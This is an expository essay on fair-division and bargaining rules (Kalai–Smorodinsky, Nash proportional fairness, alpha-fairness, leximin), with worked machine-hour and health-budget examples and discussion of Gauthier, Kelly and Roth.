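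The philosopher David Gauthier used the idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to try to show that principles of justice are the terms on which rational, self-interested people would agree to cooperate. *Morals by Agreement (Part 4)* (2010), from a series of blog posts on the book, summarises the bargain in two steps. Each person first claims as much of the gains from cooperation as they could have. These claims are almost always incompatible, so everyone must then give something up, and they settle on the distribution that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Gauthier calls this principle minimax relative concession.

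A person's relative concession is the fraction of their claim that they give up, counting only gains over the starting position, so it equals one minus the fraction they receive. The principle therefore leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome when two people bargain. Braybrooke, in *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, treats equal relative advantage and equal relative concession as mirror images, though he remarks that Gauthier needed more assumptions for this than he first thought. In the machine-hours example, agent 1 claims 120 and agent 2 claims 100.

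| Rule | Agent 1's relative concession | Agent 2's relative concession |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 37.5% | 25% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Proportional fairness | 0% | 40% |

Gauthier accepts the principle because any agreement requires some concession, and a person who expects somebody else to make a concession of a certain relative size has no rational ground for refusing to make one that is no larger. Under maximin, agent 1 would have to concede 37.5% and could object that there is an agreement in which nobody concedes more than 28.6%. Agent 2 could make the same objection to proportional fairness. Only under the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome does neither agent have this objection.

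The principle applies only to what people gain by cooperating. Hardin, in *Bargaining for Justice*, therefore calls Gauthier's theory a partial theory of distributive justice and says that it depends entirely on minimax relative concession. People keep what they had before cooperating, so the starting position matters. Gauthier excludes from it anything people gained by making others worse off. A planner who applies the rule to a budget usually has no comparable argument that the baseline is fair.

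Gauthier's argument is weakest where it moves from rationality to equal concessions. A self-interested bargainer cares about what would happen after a refusal, and has no obvious reason to care how large a concession is relative to the other party's claim. Game theorists have modelled this with two players who take turns making offers, and Kıbrıs reports that the result approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. Under that model, Gauthier's bargainers would agree on different terms from the ones he proposed.

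*Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2007) analyses a different bargaining procedure, in which two players state claims and accept a compromise only if neither could gain by pressing its claim in an ultimatum. If the players cannot revise their claims, compatible claims produce the Nash solution. If they can revise them freely, they claim the maximum and reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. So the opening claims that Gauthier assumes can come from strategic behaviour, but only under particular bargaining rules that rationality alone does not dictate.

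Other critics question whether any such bargain can yield justice. In *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification*, James Fishkin rejects Gauthier's claim that minimax relative concession defines "essential justice", and thinks that similar strategies in liberal theory face the same difficulties. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, also begins with agents limited only by rational self-interest, but sets out to defend a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion. Braybrooke asks whether the social inequalities behind people's claims are acceptable, a question that applies to the rule even when no one is bargaining.

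### Should potential determine shares?

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule favours agents who could have had a lot. Chen and Hooker illustrate this objection with a health budget that gives patients with a common cold the same fraction of their potential health as patients with chronic kidney failure.

Suppose the budget is 100 units. A kidney patient has a health score of 20 out of 100, and a full course of treatment costing 100 units would raise it to 70. Ten other patients have colds and a score of 99, and curing each of them costs 10 units. Partial treatment brings a proportional part of the benefit. Treating everyone in full would cost 200 units, so the rule gives every patient half of their possible gain. The cold patients rise to 99.5 and the kidney patient to 45. Treating the colds uses half the budget and adds 5 points of health in total. The same money would have raised the kidney patient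 by another 25.

This difference doesn't affect the allocation because the rule is scale-invariant. If a cold lowered a patient's score by a hundredth of a point instead of a whole one, the rule would still allocate 5 units to each cold. The kidney patient's much lower starting score doesn't affect the allocation either, because the rule counts only gains over the baseline. The rule also has no adjustable setting, such as the Δ of the threshold rules, that would let a planner give the sicker patient more weight.

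Chen and Hooker identify a more general problem: the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails the Pigou–Dalton condition. This common test of fairness says that moving utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, with none lost, should never make things worse. Suppose a lossless transfer of 5 units from (85.7, 71.4) to (80.7, 76.4) were feasible. The utilities would be closer together, but the rule would rank the new outcome lower because agent 1's fraction of its ideal would fall from 71% to 67%. Chen and Hooker ask why the potential that luck has given some people should determine what they receive.

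One reply is that potential can measure what each side gives up. Chen and Hooker suggest that labour and management may both regard a wage settlement as fair if they have made the same relative concession. Each side's potential gain exists only because the other side takes part, so each has some claim on it. Gauthier's theory relies on the same idea. This reply does not help with the health budget, because the patients did not create the budget by cooperating and have given up nothing to share it.

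Another reply is that ignoring the size of potential gains also prevents the worst results of maximin. In the earlier problem with a budget of 102 units, where maximin gave 100 units to the agent who was hardest to help, the three agents' ideal utilities are 102, 102 and 1.02. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent a third of its ideal, which takes 34 units per agent. The resulting utilities are (34, 34, 0.34), the same as under maximin applied to resources, but the rule doesn't require anyone to decide that resources are the right measure of advantage.

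In both cases, a patient whose potential gain is tiny gets the same fraction of it as other patients get of theirs. That seems reasonable when the patient has an incurable disease and perverse when the patient has a cold. The rule treats the two patients alike because it doesn't take into account how well off they already are.

### Claims based on outcomes nobody receives

The rule's division depends on ideal utilities that the agents usually will not get. Suppose the machine's owner limits each agent to 75 hours. Agent 2's share of 71.4 hours is already under the limit, but the limit lowers its ideal utility from 100 to 75. The rule now equalises 3*h*/120 and (100 − *h*)/75, which raises agent 1's time to 34.8 hours and cuts agent 2's to 65.2. Maximin and proportional fairness would each keep their original division, because the limit still allows it.

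Kalai and Smorodinsky would not regard this as a mistake. They rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives, and outcomes that nobody receives can still affect what a person may reasonably demand. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash had misgivings about the independence axiom, and that Luce and Raiffa criticised it in 1957 because some ways of shrinking the feasible set seem to favour one agent, which would justify adjusting the choice. Several newer versions of the axiom therefore hold the choice fixed only when the outcomes removed are in some sense balanced between the agents.

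The cap on hours is unbalanced, since it takes options from agent 2 alone. Whether agent 2 should get less as a result depends on why the options matter. In a negotiation, losing its best outcome weakens agent 2's case, and its final share may well shrink. If a planner is dividing the hours by need, the cap is unrelated to agent 2's need, so a smaller share is hard to justify.

The definition of the ideal point does exclude outcomes that the other agent would veto. If agent 2's old machine is worth 80 units, agent 2 will refuse any agreement that gives agent 1 more than 20 hours. Agent 1's ideal utility is then 60 instead of 120, and the rule gives agent 1 10 hours, for utilities of (30, 90). A variant by Kalai and Rosenthal (1978) takes the ideal from the whole feasible set, including the outcomes that would be vetoed, and gives agent 1 about 13.3 hours, for utilities of (40, 86.7). Limiting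 claims to what others could accept is easier to defend, but it does not help with the cap, where agent 2's lost options were all acceptable to agent 1.

Using ideal points also gives agents a reason to exaggerate. If agent 1 reported that it had work for 66.7 hours instead of 40, the rule would give it 40 hours, all it can use, instead of 28.6. The lie wouldn't help agent 1 under the other two rules, because maximin would still give it 25 hours and proportional fairness already gives it the 40 it can use.

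Agents can also misrepresent their attitudes to risk. In the tariff negotiation that Kıbrıs describes, a tariff *t* between 0 and 1 gives the European Union a utility of 1 − *t*. If the candidate country's utility is *t*, the rule sets the tariff at 0.5. If the country is risk-averse and its utility is the square root of *t*, the tariff drops to 0.38. A risk-averse country would therefore do better by pretending to be risk-neutral. Scale invariance does not prevent this, because it removes only the units of utility, and attitudes to risk depend on the shape of the utility function.

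## Proportional fairness: weighing percentage gains against percentage losses

Proportional fairness does not use ideal points. It compares an outcome with every feasible alternative and adds up the percentage gains and losses that each switch would bring. Frank Kelly, a Cambridge mathematician, proposed the rule in *Charging and rate control for elastic traffic* (1997) as a way to share capacity in communication networks. An outcome u* that gives every agent positive utility is proportionally fair if every feasible outcome u satisfies

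(u₁ − u₁*)/u₁* + … + (uₙ − uₙ*)/uₙ* ≤ 0

Each term is one agent's change in utility divided by its utility at u*. Nicosia and colleagues also give an equivalent form, in which the ratios uᵢ/uᵢ* add up to at most *n*, the number of agents.

In the machine-hours example, (120, 60) is proportionally fair if u₁/120 + u₂/60 never exceeds 2. The machine's limit, u₁/3 + u₂ ≤ 100, means u₂/60 is at most 5/3 − u₁/180. The sum of the two ratios is therefore at most 5/3 + u₁/360, which cannot exceed 2 because agent 1's utility cannot exceed 120.

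Switching to the maximin outcome of (75, 75), for example, would lower agent 1's utility by 37.5% and raise agent 2's by only 25%. Switching back would raise agent 1's utility by 60% and lower agent 2's by 20%, so (75, 75) is not proportionally fair.

Using percentages removes the effect of the agents' different rates. When agent 1 has *h* hours, another hour raises its utility by the fraction 1/*h* and lowers agent 2's by 1/(100 − *h*). The agent with fewer hours always gains the larger percentage from an extra hour, so the rule favours an even split. Here agent 1 gets only 40 hours because it has no more work.

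The percentages depend on the starting point. If (1, 2) and (2, 1) were the only feasible outcomes, a switch in either direction would give one agent a 100% gain and the other a 50% loss, so neither outcome would be proportionally fair. Such cases can arise with indivisible goods. Allowing a coin toss between the two would add the expected outcome (1.5, 1.5), which is proportionally fair.

### Why the rule maximises a product

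The proportionally fair outcome, where one exists, also maximises the Nash product, which is the product of the agents' utilities when the disagreement point is zero. The product is 7,200 at (120, 60), compared with 6,122 at the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome and 5,625 at the maximin outcome.

Nicosia and colleagues' proof works for any feasible set, even one made of separate points. Let u* be proportionally fair, let u be any other feasible outcome, and write rᵢ for the ratio uᵢ/uᵢ*. By definition, the average of these ratios is at most 1. The geometric mean of non-negative numbers, which is the *n*th root of their product, never exceeds their average. The product of the ratios is therefore at most 1, so the product of the utilities is no larger at u than at u*. For the maximin outcome, the ratios are 0.625 and 1.25, with an average of 0.94 and a product of 0.78.

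There can be only one proportionally fair outcome. Suppose v were another. The ratios rᵢ = vᵢ/uᵢ* would add up to at most *n* because u* is proportionally fair, and their reciprocals would add up to at most *n* because v is. The terms rᵢ + 1/rᵢ would then sum to at most 2*n*. But a positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, with equality only when the number is 1. Every ratio must therefore be 1, so the two outcomes give the same utilities.

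The converse, that an outcome with the largest product of utilities is proportionally fair, needs convexity. Suppose u* has the largest product in a convex set and gives everyone positive utility, but the percentage changes from u* to some feasible u have a positive sum. By convexity, the point a small fraction *t* of the way from u* to u is also feasible. Moving there multiplies agent *i*'s utility by 1 + *t*cᵢ, where cᵢ is the agent's percentage change from u* to u, expressed as a fraction. The logarithm of the product changes by approximately *t* times the sum of the cᵢ, which is positive, so a small enough move raises the product and contradicts the choice of u*. A proportionally fair outcome therefore always exists in a compact, convex set where some outcome gives everyone positive utility.

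Nash illustrated the product with a barter between two people, Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product is largest when Bill trades everything except the box for everything Jack owns except the hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5.

The percentage test confirms this item by item, because each person values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. The percentages are closest for the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Returning it would increase Bill's gain by 16.7% and reduce Jack's by 20%. Jack keeps the ball even though Bill values it more, because Jack gains less from the deal as a whole.

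### Nash's axioms

Nash arrived at the product by asking what conditions an agreement should meet between two highly rational people who have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences. They would not settle on an outcome if another gave both of them more. In a symmetric problem they would get equal utilities, since their skill is equal. Scale invariance comes from his definition of utility, which leaves the unit of each person's scale arbitrary.

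His remaining condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. He justifies it by arguing that two people who regard an outcome as a fair bargain should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other outcomes. The promise shrinks their feasible set but gives them no reason to change their minds.

Only the product maximiser satisfies these conditions. The proof first rescales the utilities so that this outcome becomes (1, 1). In the machine example, we divide agent 1's utility by 120 and agent 2's by 60. No feasible outcome then has a sum above 2, because moving slightly from (1, 1) towards such an outcome would raise the product above its maximum of 1.

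The feasible set therefore fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) from it. The machine can produce (1, 1), so by independence it remains the choice when the outcomes the machine cannot produce are removed. In the original units, this is (120, 60). In the rescaled units, it gives the agents the same utility and has the largest feasible sum, so it is both equal and utilitarian.

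The uniqueness proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule enlarges a smaller symmetric set, so it needs individual monotonicity, whereas Nash's proof shrinks a larger set and needs independence. Both proofs use the other three axioms in the same way, so the axioms that characterize the two rules differ only in this one.

The earlier expansion example showed how giving up monotonicity can hurt an agent. Independence also has a drawback. Suppose agent 1 can use all 100 hours, and proportional fairness gives each agent 50. If agent 2's business then shrinks until it has only 50 hours of work, proportional fairness still gives each agent 50 hours, so agent 2 gets everything it wants and agent 1 gets half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would cut agent 2 to 33.3 hours, giving each agent two thirds of its ideal.

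*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) repeats the standard criticism that shrinking the feasible set can shift the balance of power between bargainers, but the axiom prevents the solution from reflecting the shift. As with the earlier cap on hours, this matters more for predicting what negotiators will do than for a planner. Many researchers have also proposed other conditions that yield the Nash solution without the axiom.

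### Prices at congested links

Kelly reached the same rule by asking how data streams should share a network. Each user sends data along a route made up of one or more links, and each link can carry only so much. Kelly, in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, describes a procedure in which no central planner sets the rates. A link marks a fraction of the packets passing through it as a sign of congestion, and this fraction rises with the load. It serves as the link's price per unit of traffic. If user *r* sends at rate x(r) and the prices along its route add up to P(r), the rate changes over time in proportion to

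w(r) − x(r) × P(r)

The weight w(r) raises the rate steadily, and the other term is the number of marks the user receives per unit of time. The rate stops changing when x(r) × P(r) = w(r). At that point, if each mark costs one unit of money, the user pays w(r) per unit of time. On a single link with a capacity of 100, users who pay 25 and 75 get rates of 25 and 75, at a price of 1 per unit.

The resting point is proportionally fair when each user's percentage change is multiplied by its weight. At rest, w(r)/x(r) equals P(r), the price of the user's route, so if a user switches to another rate, its weighted percentage change equals the change in its traffic times that price. The total over all users equals the sum, over all links, of each link's price times the change in its load. If only full links have a nonzero price, no feasible change can increase the load on a link with a price, so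 the total cannot be positive. In Kelly's version, links have no hard limit, but congestion becomes steadily more costly, and he compares only sets of rates with the same total congestion cost.

He also proves that the rates converge to this point from any starting values. The weighted sum of the logarithms of the rates, minus the cost of congestion, keeps rising until it reaches its unique maximum. Kelly and colleagues had already proved this stability in their 1998 paper, where they also proved the stability of a second kind of algorithm, in which the network uses prices to set explicit rates.

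Users can also choose how much to pay. Each picks the payment that maximises its utility from the resulting rate minus the payment. Suppose two users share the link, which has a capacity of 100. The first gets a utility of 36 ln *x* from a rate of *x*, and the second gets 16√*x*.

The first user pays 36 whatever the price, because changing the price only adds a constant to its utility. The second pays 64 divided by the price. At a price of 1, the payments and rates are both 36 and 64, and the link is exactly full. One more unit of capacity would be worth the same to both users, so no transfer could raise their total utility.

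ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, a guide to research on the subject, summarises Kelly's 1997 paper as showing that when users' utilities are concave in their rates, sharing capacity in proportion to what they choose to pay maximises total utility. The resulting allocation is proportionally fair in rates, weighted by payment, and utilitarian in the users' own utilities.

The result assumes that users ignore the effect of their own payments on the price. Kelly considers this reasonable when there are many users. With only two, as in the example, each would have a reason to pay less.

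The payments also limit how far this account supports the rule's fairness. The rule is efficient when prices guide use, but a user with little money gets little capacity, however great the need. Kelly notes that the weights need not involve money in a network of cooperating users. Equal weights are then the simplest choice.

### The alpha-fair family

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, placed proportional fairness in a family of rules indexed by a number α, which is zero or more. The rule for a given α maximises the sum of

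uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α)

over all agents, or the sum of log uᵢ when α is 1. The corresponding test divides each agent's change by uᵢ* raised to the power α and requires the total to be zero or less for every feasible alternative. With α = 0 the test adds up plain changes in utility, which is the utilitarian criterion, and with α = 1 it adds up percentage changes.

Chen and Hooker interpret α as setting a rate of exchange between agents. If agent *j* is better off than agent *i*, one more unit for *i* makes up for a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units by *j*. If *j* has 100 units and *i* has 10, the rate is 1 for α = 0, 10 for α = 1 and 100 for α = 2. As α grows, a small gain for the worse-off agent eventually outweighs almost any loss to the better-off one.

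Mo and Walrand prove that, in the limit, the rates approach the max–min fair allocation, in which nobody's rate can rise without lowering another rate that is no larger. In a convex set, this condition maximizes the minimum rate, as maximin does, and also determines the rates above it, so it amounts to leximin.

In the machine-hours example, the ratio of agent 1's utility to agent 2's is 3^(1/α), unless agent 1 runs out of work first.

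| α | Hours to agent 1 | Utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.58 | 40 | (120, 60) | 180 |
| 2 | 36.6 | (109.8, 63.4) | 173.2 |
| 5 | 29.3 | (88.0, 70.7) | 158.7 |
| 10 | 27.1 | (81.3, 72.9) | 154.2 |
| Limit as α grows | 25 | (75, 75) | 150 |

In this example, an α of about 6 would reproduce the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, but no fixed α does so in general because the α-fair objective does not use ideal points.

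The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the Internet's standard method of controlling traffic, corresponds roughly to α = 2. A TCP sender gradually speeds up until it detects congestion, then halves its rate. Kelly shows that when signs of congestion are rare, this behaviour amounts to giving each user a utility of −*c*/(*T*²*x*), where *x* is the rate, *c* is a constant and *T* is the round-trip time of a packet and its acknowledgement. This is the formula for α = 2 with a weight of *c*/*T*², so TCP resembles Kelly's procedure but is not proportionally fair. If two connections face the same congestion and one has ten times the round-trip time of the other, it gets a tenth of the rate.

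Choosing α is difficult because, as Chen and Hooker observe, the number has no apparent meaning outside the formula. One way to choose it is to require scale invariance. When α ≠ 1, multiplying an agent's utility by a constant *b* multiplies its term in the sum by *b*^(1−α), which changes that agent's weight. At α = 1 it only adds log *b* to the sum, which doesn't change how allocations compare. If each of agent 1's hours counted as 1 unit instead of 3, the rule with α = 2 would raise its share from 36.6 hours to 40, while the rule with α = 1 would leave its share unchanged. Proportional fairness is the only scale-invariant member of the family, so the case for α = 1 is as strong as the case for scale invariance.

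### Equal products, zero utilities and unfair baselines

Chen and Hooker mainly object that proportional fairness can rank an extremely unequal outcome the same as an equal one. The outcomes (10, 10), (1, 100), (0.1, 1,000) and (0.001, 100,000) all rank equally because the two utilities multiply to 100 in each. The poorer agent's utility can approach zero without lowering the ranking, as long as the richer agent's utility grows in inverse proportion.

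Raising α above 1 limits how much the poorer agent can lose. With α = 2, an outcome that ties with (10, 10) must leave that agent more than 5. Chen and Hooker add that the problem does not arise when α is below 1, since the richer agent's utility is then bounded. But the poorer agent can still be left with nothing. With α = 0.5, for example, (10, 10) ties with (0, 40).

When the feasible set is convex, proportional fairness chooses neither of two outcomes tied in this way. If (10, 10) and (1, 100) are both feasible, so is their midpoint, (5.5, 55), which has a product of 302.5, while the tied outcomes each have a product of 100.

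Proportional fairness also guarantees every agent at least 1/*n* of its ideal utility, or half when there are two agents. By definition, the ratios uᵢ/uᵢ* add up to at most *n* for every feasible outcome, so no single ratio exceeds *n*. This holds for the outcome in which agent *i* reaches its ideal utility, so uᵢ* is at least 1/*n* of that ideal.

A weaker form of the objection remains. Someone who thinks (10, 10) is fair will object to (5.5, 55), where agent 1 loses 45% so that agent 2 can gain 450%. A defender of scale invariance would answer that (10, 10) looks equal only because of the units. Chen and Hooker reply that an axiom that rules out such comparisons arguably rules out what we need to assess fairness. The disagreement is therefore about whether the agents' utilities are comparable, which the product cannot settle.

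The rule cannot be applied if an agent gets zero utility in every possible outcome, because the product of utilities is then always zero and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Nash avoids the problem by considering only cases in which both people could gain. Similarly, a planner can leave out anyone who cannot benefit, which does not make that person worse off.

However, this remedy makes the allocation change abruptly when an agent's return reaches zero. In the earlier problem with a budget of 102 units, proportional fairness gives each of the three agents 34 units because their rates of return cancel out. The third agent gets 34 units whether each unit is worth 0.01 or 0.000001 to it. If its return is exactly zero, it gets nothing and the others get 51 units each.

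Leaving people out does not help when each person could benefit but not all at once. With one indivisible dose of a medicine and two patients, the product of their gains is zero whoever gets the dose, so the rule gives no answer unless the patients accept a lottery.

An unfair disagreement point also leads to an unfair outcome. Suppose two agents who value money alike can share 100 units if they agree. If both would get nothing without an agreement, each gets 50. Now suppose that agent 1 has seized 60 of the units and will keep them if the talks fail, while the other 40 will be lost. The agents then share the gain of 40 equally and end up with 80 and 20. The result is the same however agent 1 got the 60 units. Chen and Hooker therefore hold that bargaining arguments do not show that the Nash solution is fair in general, even if rational bargaining from a fair start would always end fairly.

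This objection applies equally to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Kalai's egalitarian solution, which also give (80, 20). Only maximin applied to utility levels is unaffected by the seizure and gives each agent 50. A planner can reply that they may choose the baseline, as Kelly does by counting rates from zero.

A baseline of zero is not always fair, though. If agent 2 must give up an old machine worth 70 units to join the agreement, the rule still selects (120, 60), which leaves agent 2 worse off than before. Measuring gains from (0, 70) instead gives (45, 85). The rule does not determine the baseline, so whoever applies it must decide which existing advantages deserve protection.

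### Other rules called proportional

"Proportional" refers to several different ideas. Kalai's "proportional solutions", which include the egalitarian solution, fix the ratio of the agents' gains in advance. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, writes this ratio as a list of positive numbers *p*, one per agent. Unequal numbers give weighted versions of the egalitarian solution.

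With *p* = (2, 1), agent 1 always gains twice as much as agent 2. In the machine-hours example this gives (120, 60), which happens to match the proportionally fair allocation.

| Agent 1's work | Kalai's solution with *p* = (2, 1) | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | (60, 30) | (60, 80) |
| 40 hours | (120, 60) | (120, 60) |
| 100 hours | (120, 60) | (150, 50) |

Kalai's solution keeps the ratio of gains fixed, even when this leaves 50 hours idle, as in the first row. Under proportional fairness, the ratio depends on what each agent can do with the hours. But the fixed ratio lets agents bargain in stages, settling a smaller problem and using the result as the disagreement point for a larger one, without changing the final outcome. Proportional fairness lacks this property. If the agents agreed on (60, 80) while agent 1 had 20 hours of work, agent 2 would refuse to go below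 80 when that work grew to 40 hours, which would block the move to (120, 60).

*Proportional Nash solutions* uses "proportional" in another sense. In a non-convex set, several outcomes can tie for the largest Nash product, and the paper proposes excluding some of them using the idea behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

In fair division, "proportionality" means that each of *n* agents gets at least 1/*n* of its value for the whole. Nicosia and colleagues mention it as a separate notion of fairness. It sets a minimum but gives no way to choose among the outcomes that meet it. The whole machine is worth 120 to agent 1 and 100 to agent 2, so any division that gives agent 1 between 20 and 50 hours is proportional in this sense.

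If each agent's ideal outcome is to have the whole resource, every proportionally fair outcome also satisfies proportionality, because it guarantees each agent at least 1/*n* of their ideal utility. Maximin can violate proportionality, as when agent 1 could use all 100 hours but gets only 25.

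## Which rules can waste utility, and when no answer exists

Maximin maximizes the lowest utility, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximizes the lowest share of an ideal gain. An alternative that made every agent better off would raise that minimum, so both rules are weakly Pareto efficient, meaning they never pick an outcome that everyone could improve on. But an alternative that helps only some agents can leave the minimum unchanged. That is why (60, 60), with 20 machine-hours idle, and (60, 80) both satisfied maximin in the earlier example.

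A proportionally fair outcome never wastes utility in this way. If an alternative gives one agent more and nobody less, the percentage changes add up to more than zero, so the original outcome is not proportionally fair. Nicosia and colleagues note that this holds for any feasible set. For example, (60, 60) is not proportionally fair when (60, 80) is feasible, because switching raises agent 2's utility by 33% and leaves agent 1's unchanged.

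Weak efficiency permits waste only when agents can't share the extra utility. Suppose agent 2 could have more without making anyone else worse off. If agent 2 could turn part of that extra into even a tiny gain for each of the others, everyone would be better off, so weak efficiency would exclude the original outcome. The two kinds of efficiency therefore coincide when agents can always trade utility, as when they divide money. They differ when someone reaches a limit, as agent 1 does when its work runs out.

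With two agents and a convex feasible set, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is fully efficient. In such a set, a weakly efficient outcome can waste utility only if one agent gets its ideal utility, as at (120, 30) in the machine-hours example. The rule cannot choose such an outcome, because it gives each agent the same fraction of its ideal utility, so the other agent would get its ideal utility too.

### A third agent who is in nobody's way

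Suppose agents 1 and 2 share a machine, and agent 3 has a small job that runs in the background whichever of them is using it. Utilities are scaled so that each agent's ideal is 1. If agent 1 always has the machine, the utilities are (1, 0, 1), and if agent 2 always has it, they are (0, 1, 1). Agents 1 and 2 can divide the time in any way, and free disposal holds.

The ideal point is (1, 1, 1), so equal shares of the ideal utilities are equal utilities. Agents 1 and 2 cannot both get more than 1/2, and the line to the ideal point leaves the feasible set at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). But (1/2, 1/2, 1) is also feasible, so agent 3 loses half its utility and no one else gains.

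Requiring equal shares causes the waste. If the rule only maximises the smallest share, every outcome from (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) to (1/2, 1/2, 1) ties, so the rule does not require the wasteful (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Nicosia and colleagues define the rule this way and consider only Pareto efficient outcomes, which leaves (1/2, 1/2, 1).

The two definitions differ even more without free disposal, which is how Roth set up the example. The feasible outcomes are then mixtures of (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so agent 3's utility always equals the sum of the other two. The three utilities can be equal only if they are all zero, so the equal-shares version gives every agent zero utility. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes this as an extreme case in which all the agents have to accept the disagreement point. Maximising the smallest share gives (1/2, 1/2, 1) instead.

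Proportional fairness also selects (1/2, 1/2, 1), with or without free disposal. For any feasible outcome (u₁, u₂, u₃), the ratios of its utilities to the selected ones sum to 2u₁ + 2u₂ + u₃, which is at most 3 because u₁ + u₂ and u₃ are each at most 1.

### Leximin, step by step

Leximin avoids the waste in the example by breaking ties. It lists the utilities in each outcome from lowest to highest and compares the lists entry by entry. The better outcome is the one with the higher number at the first entry where the lists differ. So (1/2, 1/2, 1) is better than (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), because the lists differ only in the last entry, where the first has the higher number. Leximin refines maximin when applied to utilities, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when applied to shares of ideal gains.

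The leximin outcome can also be found directly, using a method that *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* (Driesen, 2012) describes for convex sets. All agents' utilities rise together until some can go no further. Those stay fixed while the others keep rising, and this repeats until none can rise. In the example, all three agents rise to 1/2, where agents 1 and 2 stop, and agent 3 continues to 1.

The procedure can take several stages. Suppose three agents with 20, 30 and 100 hours of work share 100 machine-hours, and each gets 1 unit of utility per hour.

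| Stage | Agents still rising | Utilities at the end | Hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | (20, 20, 20) | 60 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | (20, 30, 30) | 80 |
| 3 | 3 | (20, 30, 50) | 100 |

Maximin alone would accept the outcome of stage 1, which leaves 40 hours idle.

Convexity ensures that at least one agent stops at every stage. Otherwise, for each agent still rising, some feasible outcome would raise that agent and lower nobody. The average of those outcomes would raise all of these agents at once, so the stage would not have ended. Convexity also makes the answer unique, which Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) state as a lemma in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*. For instance, if (1, 2) and (2, 1) tied, their average, (1.5, 1.5), would be better than either.

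The choice between the two versions matters in applications with many parties. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to choose one prediction model for several groups of people, measuring each group's gain by how much the model reduces that group's prediction error. Han, Banerjee and Sun note that with more than two groups the rule can produce several answers or wasteful ones, and that leximin refines it.

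Leximin prevents waste only when one agent's utility can be raised without lowering anyone else's. Suppose agent 3's background job slows the machine slightly, so that u₁ + u₂ + 0.001u₃ can be at most 1. Leximin then gives all three agents about 0.49975, while proportional fairness gives (0.4995, 0.4995, 1). Leximin thus halves agent 3's utility to give the other two an extra 0.00025 each. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, so efficiency is no reason to reject leximin here. But under leximin, a tiny change in the feasible set has cut agent 3's utility from 1 to about 1/2, which is hard to defend if the planner knows the slowdown only approximately.

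### Roth's impossibility and Imai's repair

With three or more agents, no rule, including leximin, can satisfy all the axioms that Kalai and Smorodinsky used for two agents. Roth proved that Pareto efficiency, symmetry and restricted monotonicity conflict even without scale invariance. Restricted monotonicity requires that no agent lose when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same.

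The proof compares the example with a larger set. In the original set, every efficient outcome gives agent 3 a utility of 1. The larger set contains all outcomes in which nobody gets more than 1 and the three utilities add up to at most 2, so any two agents can have their ideal utilities, but not all three. The agents are interchangeable in this set, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 2/3. But the ideal point is (1, 1, 1) in both sets, so under restricted monotonicity agent 3 must still get 1. No rule can therefore satisfy all three axioms. The same argument works for *n* agents if the utilities add up to at most *n* − 1, and each agent then gets (*n* − 1)/*n*.

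Monotonicity looks like the least reasonable axiom here. Agent 3 had its full utility only because nothing it gave up could help the others. Once a sacrifice can help them, asking agent 3 to make one seems fair.

Imai weakened monotonicity for this purpose. In his version, as Driesen states it, an agent must not lose when the feasible set grows and the combinations of utilities open to the other agents, not just their individual ideal utilities, stay the same. In Roth's example, agents 1 and 2 could get at most 1 between them in the original set but can get 1 each in the larger set, so the axiom doesn't apply to agent 3. It does apply to agent 1, because agents 2 and 3 could already get 1 each, and to agent 2 for the same reason. Both gain, from 1/2 to 2/3.

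With two agents, the other agent's "combinations" are just its utilities from zero up to its ideal, so Imai's axiom is the same as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. According to Driesen, the axiom is appealing because it means no agent can gain from destroying its own utility.

Imai proved that the leximin version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only rule that satisfies this axiom, efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a limited form of independence. The limited form applies only when the ideal point stays the same, so it would not cover the earlier cap of 75 hours per agent. The two-agent theorem needs no independence axiom.

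The other way to resolve Roth's conflict is to keep restricted monotonicity and accept weak efficiency. The survey *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) reports a 1991 theorem by Conley and Wilkie that singles out the equal-shares version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule under these conditions. The theorem assumes free disposal but not convexity, and holds for any number of agents.

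The proof compares the feasible set with two symmetric sets, a smaller one inside it and a larger one that contains it. With utilities rescaled so that every agent's ideal is 1, let *t* be the utility that the rule gives each agent. The smaller set contains the outcome in which everyone gets *t*, the outcomes in which one agent gets 1 and the rest get nothing, and everything below these. The larger set contains every outcome in which nobody gets more than 1 and at least one agent gets *t* or less. In both sets, symmetry and weak efficiency give everyone *t*. Monotonicity then requires that everyone get at least *t* in the feasible set, because it contains the smaller set, and at most *t*, because it lies inside the larger one.

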